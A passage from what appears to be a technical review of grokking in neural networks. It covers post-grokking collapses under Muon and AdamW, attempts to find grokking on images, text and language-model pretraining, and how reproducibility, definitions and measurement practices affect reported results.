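The failures are common with Muon. In six of the nine Muon settings, both accuracies were below 95% in at least one check after grokking. Networks trained entirely with AdamW also lost test accuracy, mainly at high learning rates. The table gives the number of checks with test accuracy below 95% after grokking, out of roughly a thousand checks per run.

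| AdamW learning rate | Settings that grokked | Checks below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 of 3 | 0 in both |
| 0.003 | 2 of 2 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 258 and 918 |

These results come from single runs, so the zeros may not hold for other seeds. Janati and colleagues repeated their selected AdamW setting, which uses a learning rate of 0.001, with five seeds. Test accuracy dropped below 95% once or twice in four of them, and the lowest value was 27.6%. With the selected Muon setting, it dropped below 95% between 137 and 321 times in every seed.

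### Finding the damaging update

To find out which part of the network fails, Janati and colleagues saved the network immediately before and after the update that caused a collapse. They then swapped parts between the two versions without retraining. If the old readout works with the new features, and the new readout fails with the old features, the change to the readout caused the collapse.

| Seed | Before the update | New features, old readout | Old features, new readout | After the update |
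|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 98.7% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

In all five seeds, updating only the features left test accuracy unchanged or improved it, while updating only the readout reproduced nearly all of the drop in accuracy. AdamW trains the readout in this set-up, so the update that caused the collapse did not come directly from Muon.

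The step was so destructive because the features had acquired an enormous average. Let h be the feature vector for one input, μ the average feature vector over the training set, and ΔW the change in the readout. The change in the logits is

ΔW h = ΔW (h − μ) + ΔW μ

The last term raises the logits of some answers and lowers others by the same amounts for every input. Just before the failures, the length of the average feature vector was between about 10,400 and 12,200. The readout's learning rate was 0.00025, and each answer has 128 readout weights. Changing each of these weights by the learning rate could shift that answer's logit by up to about 30 for every input.

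Janati and colleagues checked this by applying one term at a time. The shared shift ΔW μ alone gave a test accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the full update's in every seed. The other term alone left test accuracy between 87% and 100%.

The collapsed networks still held most of what they had learned. A new linear readout, fitted only to training examples, reached 98.2% to 100% test accuracy on the features of collapsed checkpoints. The same procedure reached at most 0.23% on untrained networks and 1.12% on networks that had only memorised the training examples. This explains how a network can go from near chance to almost perfect accuracy within a few hundred steps, since it only has to repair the readout, not relearn addition.

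### Accurate loss prevents some joint collapses

The average feature vector grows, which suggests the numerical feature inflation that Liu, Cao and colleagues described, in which softmax collapse leaves the logit gradients unbalanced. To test this, Janati and colleagues restarted all five runs from step 6,000, after the networks had grokked, with different changes.

| Change from step 6,000 | Runs with a joint collapse | When the first collapse occurred |
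|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | Steps 16,056–18,069 |
| Muon's learning rate cut to a tenth | 5 of 5 | Steps 17,041–19,439 |
| Cross-entropy computed accurately | 0 of 5 | None by step 100,000 |

With the accurate loss, the lowest test accuracy measured in any run was 98.9%, and every run finished at 100%. The rest of the network still used 32-bit arithmetic, so errors in the loss were enough to cause the collapse. Cutting Muon's learning rate also weakened its weight decay, so that row is a poor test of step size alone.

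Janati and colleagues tested a narrower correction over a shorter period, forcing each example's logit gradients to sum to zero from step 15,000 to step 20,000. Test accuracy did not collapse in any of the five runs, even though the gradients were still wrong by 53% to 86% at the end. The gradients' failure to sum to zero therefore mattered more than the overall size of their error.

Correcting the gradient only at the fatal update did not save any of the five networks. By then, the features had already grown and AdamW's running averages contained the earlier errors. The fatal update went in the right direction but too far. Taking 0.1% or 1% of the step lowered the training loss, but the full step went far past the point where the loss began to rise.

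### Collapse with RMS normalisation

The same correction failed in a slightly different transformer. Janati and colleagues used the accurate loss from the first step and added RMS normalisation, which divides each internal vector by the root mean square of its entries, before the attention layer, the hidden layer and the readout. All four new runs grokked and then collapsed between steps 14,271 and 15,789. An earlier pilot run also grokked, then collapsed at step 28,495.

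Loss rounding cannot explain these failures, because the logit gradients just before them were accurate to within one part in ten million. The readout mechanism cannot explain them either, because normalisation fixes the length of the vector reaching the readout at about 11, so an average in the thousands cannot build up there.

To locate the damage, they divided the network into embeddings, hidden matrices and readout, and tested all eight combinations of old and new parts. In the four new runs, every combination with the old embeddings kept at least 97.9% test accuracy. Changing only the embeddings caused a joint collapse each time. In two runs, also changing the hidden matrices slightly reduced the damage.

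Less information survived than in the networks without normalisation. A newly fitted readout recovered 94% test accuracy in one run and 65% in another, but only 17% and 3% in the other two. The low accuracies show that replacing the readout does not reliably restore performance, but they do not prove that the information was gone, since a nonlinear decoder might have recovered more. Janati and colleagues have not established why the embedding update was so harmful.

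Freezing parts of the network can prevent collapse, but this does not establish what causes it. In one-layer transformers without normalisation, the embeddings and readout were frozen about 2,000 steps after grokking while Muon continued to train the hidden matrices. Test accuracy was at least 95% at every check in five runs, which covered a total of 451,400 steps after grokking. In a four-layer network, the same intervention reduced the number of checks with test accuracy below 90% from 1,353 to 66.

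## Does grokking occur on images, text and in large-scale training?

On ordinary images and text, researchers have mostly produced delayed generalisation by choosing settings that favour it, such as oversized initial weights and a small training set. A standard transformer also generalises very late when it learns to combine facts, but the facts are artificial and each one appears about a thousand times in training. In language-model pretraining, where most text appears only once, researchers have found lags between related abilities. These lags began before the networks had fitted their training text, so they resemble grokking only loosely.

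### Classifying reviews

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had delayed generalisation on film reviews by starting with weights six times the usual size. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu and colleagues used a similar method on a one-layer transformer trained to label IMDb reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the initial weights by 10, set weight decay to 0.01 and turned off dropout, a regulariser that randomly disables parts of the network during training. The network had memorised its training set by about step 20,000, when test accuracy was still near chance level (50%). Test accuracy jumped to about 87% at around step 350,000.

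The initial weights can explain most of this delay. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.001% per step, so reversing a tenfold increase in the weights takes about 230,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues describe their settings as a slowed-down version of modern training.

They define the critical data size as the smallest training set with which the network fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. They report its value only for modular addition.

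| Data | Full training set | Critical size | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 9,576 | About 2,000 | Time to generalise falls from 3,500 steps to 500 |
| IMDb reviews | 21,072 | Curve only | Accuracy rises from about 67% to 80%, and the time settles at about 400,000 steps |
| Yelp reviews | 352,232 | Curve only | Above 10% of the data, training and test accuracy rise together |

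Test accuracy on addition was below 50% with 1,500 examples and about 100% with 2,000, so almost any accuracy threshold gives a similar critical size. Accuracy rose much more gradually on reviews. Cutting the Yelp data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so a small change in the threshold could change the critical size tenfold. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language needs messier internal representations than arithmetic, and that large datasets contain many partial patterns to learn.

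The IMDb result also fits their hypothesis poorly. They predict that the delay disappears with plenty of data, but the time to generalise stayed near 400,000 steps, as one would expect if it depended on how quickly oversized weights shrink. They conjecture that large language models do grok, but that abundant data and stronger regularisation hide it. The Yelp runs show the delay disappearing as data is added, which is equally compatible with there being no hidden delay.

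### Delayed robustness in image networks

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for a delay without enlarging the initial weights. They measured accuracy on adversarial examples, which are test images with small changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. They created these examples by repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that increased the loss, up to a fixed limit per pixel. They made new examples throughout training so that the attack always targeted the current network.

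A ResNet18 image network began to resist these attacks after about 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. By step 200,000, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on normal ones. Humayun and colleagues found similar delays on CIFAR-100, on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text. Most of these runs used no weight decay.

Adversarial accuracy is a different quantity from test accuracy because it depends on the worst small change to an image. Suppose that the network's margin for the correct answer is 0.5, and that changing any one pixel value by 1 would shift the margin by 0.01. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing each by 0.03 in a random direction would typically shift the margin by only

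0.01 × 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 0.02

because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who picks the worst direction for every pixel shifts it by

0.01 × 0.03 × 3,072 ≈ 0.92

and the answer becomes wrong. A network can therefore have excellent test accuracy and almost no robustness.

In the CIFAR-10 run, robustness improved after test accuracy had levelled off. This shows that a network can keep improving in a useful way after its test accuracy stops rising, but it is not grokking in the usual sense, and the paper's title overstates the result.

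Humayun and colleagues explain the delay by how a ReLU network divides up its inputs. The network is linear within each small region where the same units are active, and a unit switches on or off at the boundary between regions. They counted the boundaries near each data point. The number usually fell, rose while the network fitted its training set, and then fell again. In the last stage, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered where the network switches from one answer to another. The function around each image became smoother, so small changes to the image affected the output less. They do not know why this happens so late.

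The image networks were also unusual in that they all lacked batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets. Adding it removed the delayed robustness or postponed it greatly. Weight decay also affected these networks differently from how it usually affects grokking. Raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 it could speed up or slow down the movement of the boundaries, depending on its strength. Explanations of grokking that rely on weight decay therefore do not directly apply to these results.

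### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a long delay before generalization on a task closer to language. For example, a network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" must complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step.

They generated an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts, and split the 40,000 basic facts into two groups:

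- **Main group (95%).** Training included all of these facts and a random share of the two-step conclusions that follow from them. The remaining conclusions formed the main test set.
- **Isolated group (5%).** Training included these facts, but none of the conclusions that follow from them. Those conclusions formed a harder test set.

The network was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.1. When the training data contained 7.2 conclusions for each basic fact in the main group, the network passed 99% training accuracy at about step 14,000, by which point its accuracy on the main test set had not exceeded 9.2%. That test accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. At a batch size of 512, the network took about 23 passes through the data to fit the training set and more than 1,100 to generalise.

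The network generalized much faster when the ratio of conclusions to basic facts was higher. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting its training set, so there was no delay. Adding entities while keeping the ratio at 9 made the training set larger but left the gap between the training and test curves about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size.

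However, the ratio is roughly proportional to the training fraction. Each fact in the main group leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, about 19 of them in the main group, so each fact has only about 19 possible conclusions. Ratios of 7.2, 9 and 18 therefore correspond to training on about 38%, 47% and 95% of all the conclusions. As with modular addition, the delay disappears when the training fraction is high.

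Their explanation also resembles that of Varma and colleagues. With N basic facts and a ratio of φ, memorising everything means storing (1 + φ)N items. The general solution needs at most 2N, because it keeps one copy of the facts for the first step and another for the second. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising therefore takes at least four times as much storage, however large N is. Because the general solution's storage grows with the number of facts, there is a critical ratio rather than a critical number of examples as in modular addition, where the general rule takes a fixed amount of storage.

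The two copies also explain the network's main failure, which was that accuracy on conclusions from the isolated facts stayed at zero even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues traced how information moved through the network and found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. The isolated facts had never been the second fact in a training example, so nothing in training led the upper layers to store them. Sharing weights between layers improved the results.

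A comparison task, such as determining which of two people was older, did not have this problem. The network could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on the isolated facts.

Grokking is harder to produce on real knowledge bases because they often contain too few inferred facts. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) argues that researchers must add enough of these to a real knowledge graph before a transformer can learn the two-step rule. If each entity had only two facts, a random graph would yield about two inferred facts per original fact, well below the ratios that Wang and colleagues used.

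Researchers also disagree about what the long training adds. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that share weights between layers used the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking. On this account, grokking connects memorised facts to a path that already exists. The paper also reports that a grokked network may not apply the path to new facts as well as expected.

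### Bigger networks on small tasks

Large-scale training uses larger networks and more data than these experiments. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) varied only the network's size, from 12,000 to 50 million weights, on small arithmetic tables. Networks of every size grokked the easiest version of the task, although the median time rose from 700 epochs to 2,300. In a harder version, where some digits stood for different values in the first and second positions, 7 of 12 runs grokked at the smallest size, 2 at one million weights and none at 50 million.

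Size alone therefore does not remove late generalisation, and it can make generalising harder. But Ootani counts any lasting rise to 70% test accuracy as grokking, so these figures measure when a network generalises, not how long after it fits the training data. Ootani also warns that the figures do not show what happens on tasks with too many possible examples to list in full.

### What "fitted" means in pretraining

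A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It is usually trained on most of that text only once, so there is no small training set for it to memorise first. Two studies replaced training accuracy with other measures.

| Study | When material counts as fitted | When the network counts as generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Near-perfect accuracy on the training examples | Near-perfect accuracy on other entries in the same table |
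| Li and colleagues | Loss on a training text falls below a threshold and stays near its final value | Benchmark questions on a similar subject are answered correctly from then on |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on sentence pairs whose key phrase occurs in the training text | 80% accuracy on pairs whose key phrase does not occur there |

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion weights. They reported "local grokking", in which the loss on a group of texts levelled off and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. Among mathematical texts, this lag was longer for those the model fitted later. They did not find a single point at which the model had memorised most of its data and then began to generalise.

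Li and colleagues define memorising very loosely. They set the loss threshold separately for each subject, so that 20–25% of the texts would qualify as memorised before the last checkpoint. For scientific text, they tested thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2, the typical probability of the correct next token is only e⁻², or about 14%. A text can even qualify before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have called it generalisation.

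Their method also creates some of the pattern. They grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy must rise sharply at that checkpoint. They then matched these groups to groups of texts with similar meanings, concentrating on texts that the model had fitted early, which leaves more time for accuracy to rise afterwards. Answering a mathematics question is also harder than predicting mathematical prose, so the model may learn to do it later even without memorisation.

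Their more useful finding may be about the model's internals. OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, texts within a subject came to use more similar sequences of experts. This similarity had an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 with benchmark accuracy in all four subjects. But the correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

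Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise Li and colleagues for defining grokking by training loss alone and for fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it. They tested grammar instead. Each test item is a pair such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", and the model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so chance accuracy is 50%. An item counts as exposed if either key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", occurs word for word in the training text.

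Small models, mostly with 60 million weights, were trained for 2,000 steps. They reached 80% accuracy on exposed items 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed ones. In most runs, random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag, so the group sizes are unlikely to explain it.

The evidence is still some way from grokking:

- The final training loss was 4.00, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. The models were far from fitting their training text.
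- Only five of the 67 grammar test sets remained in the analysis. The selection removed sets that the models learned too early or never learned, and one eligible set that showed no lag.
- Phrases that occur word for word in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner. The random splits do not control for this.
- An item counts as exposed even if its phrase first occurs near step 2,000, long after the model has learned to answer it.

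A simpler description is that the models learned a rule on familiar phrases and soon extended it to less familiar ones. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) notes that similar learning curves can have different causes. Other language models have changed internally before their performance visibly improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites one study in which circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat. But the survey concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining.

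### Repeating the same text

Grokking would matter more for language models if developers ran out of new text and had to train on the same text many times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training could then shift a model from memorising to generalising. This suggestion extrapolates from small tasks and was not measured.

The available measurement shows no delayed improvement on unseen text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a standard model trained repeatedly on a fixed body of text had its lowest loss on unseen text at around epoch 16, and the loss then rose steadily for the rest of the run. It could still have fallen with longer training, since test loss also rose for a long time before Power and colleagues' network generalised. But a developer would have to pay for a lot of apparently harmful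 training with no evidence that the loss would recover.

### Is grokking worth explaining?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is not a problem for people who train real models, because it occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, weakens as data is added, and has appeared on other kinds of data only with greatly enlarged initial weights. An explanation that covers only grokking would therefore solve a puzzle rather than a practical problem.

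They illustrate the danger with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded a network's weights and counted how many were prime, and the count tracked test performance during grokking. The theory fits the curve but predicts nothing about other networks. They recommend using grokking to test broad theories that also make predictions about ordinary training, such as theories of how networks learn features.

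Wang and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception to the factual claim, because a standard transformer showed the long delay on a language-like task. However, the task was set in an artificial world, and the delay disappeared when the training data included most of the conclusions.

The main reply is that work on grokking has produced usable methods. Jeffares and van der Schaar partly agree, crediting grokking with drawing attention to numerical errors in softmax. Some of the methods are more useful outside grokking than others. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) first train a weaker model and then transfer its embeddings to the main network, which generalises without the delay. This is most useful when generalisation would otherwise be delayed. Grokfast and the methods that Walker and colleagues compared with it have the same limitation when their benefit is measured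 only as faster grokking.

The case for using a method outside grokking experiments is stronger when it addresses a wider problem. The corrected cross-entropy loss of Barron and colleagues fixes an error in standard software that also causes spikes on CIFAR-10 images. StableMax, by contrast, made an ImageNet classifier less accurate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* applies a learning-rate method developed on grokking to image classifiers that train first on part of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. These classifiers have to overwrite features they have already learned, which is a practical difficulty whenever new data arrives.

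The pretraining studies propose a further use, tracking when a model begins to generalise. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring the paths through the experts instead of running resource-intensive benchmark tests. Muckatira and colleagues suggest changing the mix of training text once a skill has generalised, but they have not tested whether this produces a better model.

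## Why are grokking results hard to reproduce, and how should they be reported?

Whether a run groks can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In the best test of this, the order changed which random seeds grokked but had no detectable effect on how many did. A single run is therefore poor evidence about the effect of any setting. Comparing studies is even harder because researchers define grokking differently, stop training at different times and check accuracy at different intervals.

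### The same seed can give two outcomes

Two training runs with the same random seed can differ because the seed does not fix the order of additions. Every training step sums long lists of products, and a processor with several threads may split a list into parts, sum each part and then combine the totals. The order can change the result because a computer rounds after each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1, so adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 twice still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 2⁻²³, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.00000012.

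Ootani tested whether such differences matter by training the 11,856-weight transformer on (a + b) mod 10 twice for each of 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. The data split and batch order varied between seeds but were the same for both runs in a pair. All runs started from the same pretrained network. The threshold for grokking was again 70% test accuracy.

| | Grokked with four threads | Did not | Total |
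|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked with one thread | 53 | 21 | 74 |
| Did not | 28 | 198 | 226 |
| Total | 81 | 219 | 300 |

The thread count changed the outcome for 49 seeds, or 16%. These seeds split 21 to 28, and a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time if neither thread count made grokking more likely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in grok rates is −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points, which rules out a large overall effect but not a small one. Ootani also compared four threads with sixteen, which add in the same order on this processor, and got identical results.

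Ootani then compared a CPU with a GPU on 100 seeds, using a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The grok rates were again almost equal, with 86 seeds grokking on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds grokked on only one device. Of the seeds that grokked on the CPU, 88% also grokked on the GPU, compared with 64% of those that failed on the CPU. Success on one device is therefore only weak evidence that the same seed will succeed on the other.

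Some of these changes are small differences in accuracy that cross the threshold. As the threshold varies between 60% and 80%, the number of seeds affected by thread count ranges from 45 to 62, and the number affected by device ranges from 8 to 23. Other changes are large, such as when switching from one thread to four changed one seed's accuracy from 80% to 0% and another's from 25% to 100%.

This sensitivity also occurs outside grokking. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that changing one weight by the smallest possible amount in 32-bit arithmetic produced as much variation between trained networks as other sources of randomness. Networks that generalise can also differ internally. *Grokking on modular addition*, a published collection of training runs, describes two runs with the same seed that learned different trigonometric frequencies, and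 attributes the difference to the order in which the GPU added numbers.

### Three stories that Ootani withdrew

Before running the paired tests, Ootani had three striking results that seemed worth publishing:

- The network could not learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10.
- Changing the thread count cut the grok rate from 95% to 55%.
- Running on a GPU cut it from 95% to 45%.

The thread and GPU effects disappeared in the paired tests. Ootani calls the percentages grok rates but also says that each result came from one seed. One seed cannot give a rate of 55%, so the percentages are probably test accuracies.

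The conclusion that the network couldn't learn the task was a different kind of mistake. It was based on ten failures in ten runs at about 8% coverage, so more seeds would not have exposed it. The settings were the problem, since the same network learned the task at 40% coverage. In another passage, Ootani also credits stronger weight decay.

Like Ootani's coverage experiments, the paired tests mainly measure whether a network generalises, rather than how late. The delay also varies between seeds. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the delays of the two-layer networks differed more than tenfold under identical settings. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each and found much less variation. The standard deviation of the time to generalise was typically 8% of the mean, and the highest value, 18%, came from a configuration near the edge of the grokking range.

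The choice of training examples matters too, and many studies use only one random split. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports that 0, 11 and 16 of 16 runs grokked in three configurations, but each configuration combined a training fraction with a particular split. The paper concludes that several splits per fraction would be needed to show an effect of the fraction. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* combined five splits with five initialisation seeds. Its one-layer spherical network generalised earlier than the ordinary one on every split, but the average lead ranged from 37,360 to 48,960 epochs depending on the split.

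### What counts as grokking

Several recent studies require more than a single good score to count a run as grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires repeated success because accuracy can swing rapidly at high learning rates. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires a minimum delay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) separates grokking from early generalisation by the step at which test accuracy reaches 99%, using a cut-off chosen after seeing the results.

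| Study | A run counts as grokking when |
|---|---|
| Ootani, paired tests | Test accuracy reaches 70% at any check |
| Janati and colleagues | Test accuracy is at least 95% at five checks in a row |
| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | Test accuracy is at least 98% at three checks in a row |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | Test accuracy reaches 99%, with the delay counted from 99% training accuracy |
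| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | Test accuracy passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100% |

Only the last definition in the table excludes a network whose training and test accuracy rise together. A run that peaks at 75% accuracy counts as grokking under only the first definition.

The definition of success can reverse a ranking. In Wang's tests, the one-round version of Muon reached first success sooner than the five-round version but took longer to reach lasting success. When Wang repeated the comparison with eight seeds, six of the one-round runs collapsed after first reaching 95%.

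*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* shows a similar conflict between measures. In its experiments, 25 ordinary two-layer networks and 25 spherical ones were each trained for 50,000 epochs without early stopping.

| Measure | Ordinary | Spherical |
|---|---|---|
| Average epoch at which test accuracy first passed 95% | 18,368 | 1,608 |
| Runs that later fell to 95% or below | 22 | 7 |
| Runs above 95% at the end | 23 | 20 |

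The spherical network reached the threshold sooner and fell back below it less often, but fewer of its runs finished above it. If training had stopped when each run first reached the threshold, every run of both networks would have counted as a success. The researchers chose to measure speed in advance but added the other two measures after seeing the results, so the difference in how many runs finished above the threshold needs a new test.

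Readers' impression of grokking also depends on which runs a paper shows. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained 1,000 networks, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of those, only 105 had a long enough plateau and a fast enough rise to meet its criteria for a clear example. This selection is reasonable for studying the transition, but the selected curves cannot show that a long delay or a sudden jump is typical.

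### "Did not grok" means "not before the run ended"

A run that has not generalised when training stops gives only a lower bound on the time it needs. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such runs out makes generalisation look faster than it is. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* gives an average delay of 72,000 steps for its two-layer networks, based on the four that grokked. The fifth had fitted its training set by step 2,000 but had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000. Its delay was therefore at least 398,000 steps, which raises the average for all five to at least 137,000. The median for all five is 32,000 steps, regardless of when, or whether, the fifth would have generalised.

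Another remedy is to count every unfinished run as if it had succeeded at the final step. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* reports this "restricted mean" alongside the ordinary average. In two of its settings without weight decay, the two measures disagree:

- With a logit scale of 1, nine of ten spherical networks grokked, after 911 epochs on average. Counting the failure as 50,000 raises the average to 5,820.
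- With a logit scale of 10, all ten grokked, after 1,240 epochs on average.

The first setting is faster if the failure is ignored but much slower if it is counted. The restricted mean still depends on run length, so it is only comparable between experiments with the same limit.

The best way to investigate a failure to grok is to train for longer. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani did this for the task with conflicting digit meanings, which no 50-million-weight network had grokked by epoch 15,000. With three times as many epochs and a lower learning rate, 1 of 12 networks grokked it. Stopping slightly too soon therefore doesn't fully explain the low success rate, though much longer training could still change that rate.

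### Short failures between checks

A network's test accuracy can collapse and recover between two checks. In one run by Janati and colleagues, it fell from 100% to 19% within ten steps and was back at 99.9% within 300. Checks made every 1,000 steps have a 70% chance of missing a failure that lasts 300 steps. A record with no failures therefore shows only that none occurred at the steps tested.

Janati and colleagues improved their monitoring in later experiments with little extra computation. They measured training accuracy at every step and tested the network on the remaining examples whenever training accuracy dropped below the failure threshold. This catches every joint collapse of training and test accuracy, but it can miss a brief drop in test accuracy alone, which would need frequent testing to detect.

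If a study reports the best score, checking more often makes that score overstate what the network has learned. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of reaching some score by luck at each check. Over 150 independent checks, it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once. Successive checks of one network are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but the best score is still too high.

### How plots and thresholds sharpen the jump

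Researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis because the delay can be hundreds of times longer than the time to fit the training set, but this can make a gradual improvement look sudden. In Power and colleagues' main run, most of the rise in test accuracy took place between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is 90% of training but only a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

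Accuracy thresholds have a similar effect, turning a smooth fall in error into a jump, as in the earlier regression example. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a linear model in which an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below ε. When the test loss is L, test accuracy is

erf(√(ε/2L))

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of normally distributed errors that fall within a limit. With ε = 0.001, reducing the loss from 1 to 0.1 raises accuracy only from 3% to 8%. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises accuracy from 25% to 68%.

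Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model an artefact of how accuracy is defined. The definition explains the jump in accuracy but not the delay, because the test loss falls more slowly than the training loss. Plotting both loss and accuracy separates the two effects, as *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) does for a single run on modular arithmetic.

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same type of S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy, then compares when each curve rises and how steeply. Because the fit uses the whole curve, it is less sensitive to a single noisy measurement than recording when accuracy crosses a threshold. A poor fit is a sign that the method does not apply. The method works less well when training accuracy jumps almost immediately, which is common in grokking experiments.

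A steep curve is also not enough to establish a phase transition, a term that many papers borrow from physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that using the term requires a measurable quantity that is linked to the mechanism and distinguishes memorising from learning the rule. That quantity should change more sharply as the network, dataset or amount of computation grows.

### Measurements taken at the moment of grokking

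Many studies measure the inside of a network when test accuracy rises and treat the result as a property of the general solution. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether the measurement has settled by then. The main quantity was the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which estimates how many independent directions the matrix uses. If σᵢ is the matrix's strength along direction i, its effective rank is

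exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ²

A matrix that uses 50 directions equally has an effective rank of 50.

Truong trained two-layer MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, using six seeds per setting and holding the weight norm at different levels. When the networks first reached 90% test accuracy, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the fastest settings for addition, it fell from about 50 to 7. The fall was nearly complete only about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, roughly twice as far into training as grokking itself.

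Measurements taken at the moment of grokking can also hide differences between settings. At two neighbouring norms, the networks had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they grokked, but one ended at 42 and the other at 12. The network that ended at 42 never reached perfect test accuracy, so Truong excludes such cases before comparing settings.

The overstatement was smaller in a transformer without normalisation, where the rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. Layer normalisation seems to affect when the rank falls. In a smaller experiment, 87% of the fall had occurred by the time a transformer without layer normalisation grokked, compared with 25% after Truong added it. This test used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

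Truong recommends recording internal measurements well past grokking and reporting separately when accuracy rises and when each measurement settles. The final value also needs checking, because in one group of networks the rank levelled off at about 22, then dropped to about 4 much later. Truong also corrected an earlier conclusion of the same study. With five norm settings for addition, the settling time appeared to rise almost perfectly with the norm (a rank correlation of 0.95), but with nine settings the correlation was 0.29.

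The audit gives grounds for rechecking some published results, though it does not identify any that are wrong for this reason. Wang, for example, found that at the moment of grokking, the largest singular value of the weights was about three times as high with AdamW as with Muon. The two optimisers grok at different steps and may settle at different speeds, so comparing them later in training would be safer.

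Not every network compresses after it generalises. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* compared networks after the same number of epochs and found that the effective dimension of the embeddings in its one-layer spherical network rose from about 72 at the start to about 80 at epoch 50,000, when test accuracy was 100%.

### Tasks small enough to check completely

In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani argues for studying tasks with so few inputs that researchers can test all of them and calculate the best possible score. The experiments used tables with 100 entries, three sizes of network and 12 seeds per setting.

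In one experiment, Ootani removed from training every example containing certain values of one operand. Under stated assumptions about which rules are possible, the network then has no information about what those values do. On a test set of 30 entries, removing 0, 1, 2 or 3 values limits the expected accuracy to 100%, 71%, 43% or 14%, respectively. None of the 144 networks finished significantly above its limit. When Ootani used each network's best score instead of its final one, four appeared to exceed the limit, but only because repeated checking produces some high scores by chance. All four were in the setting with the 14% limit.

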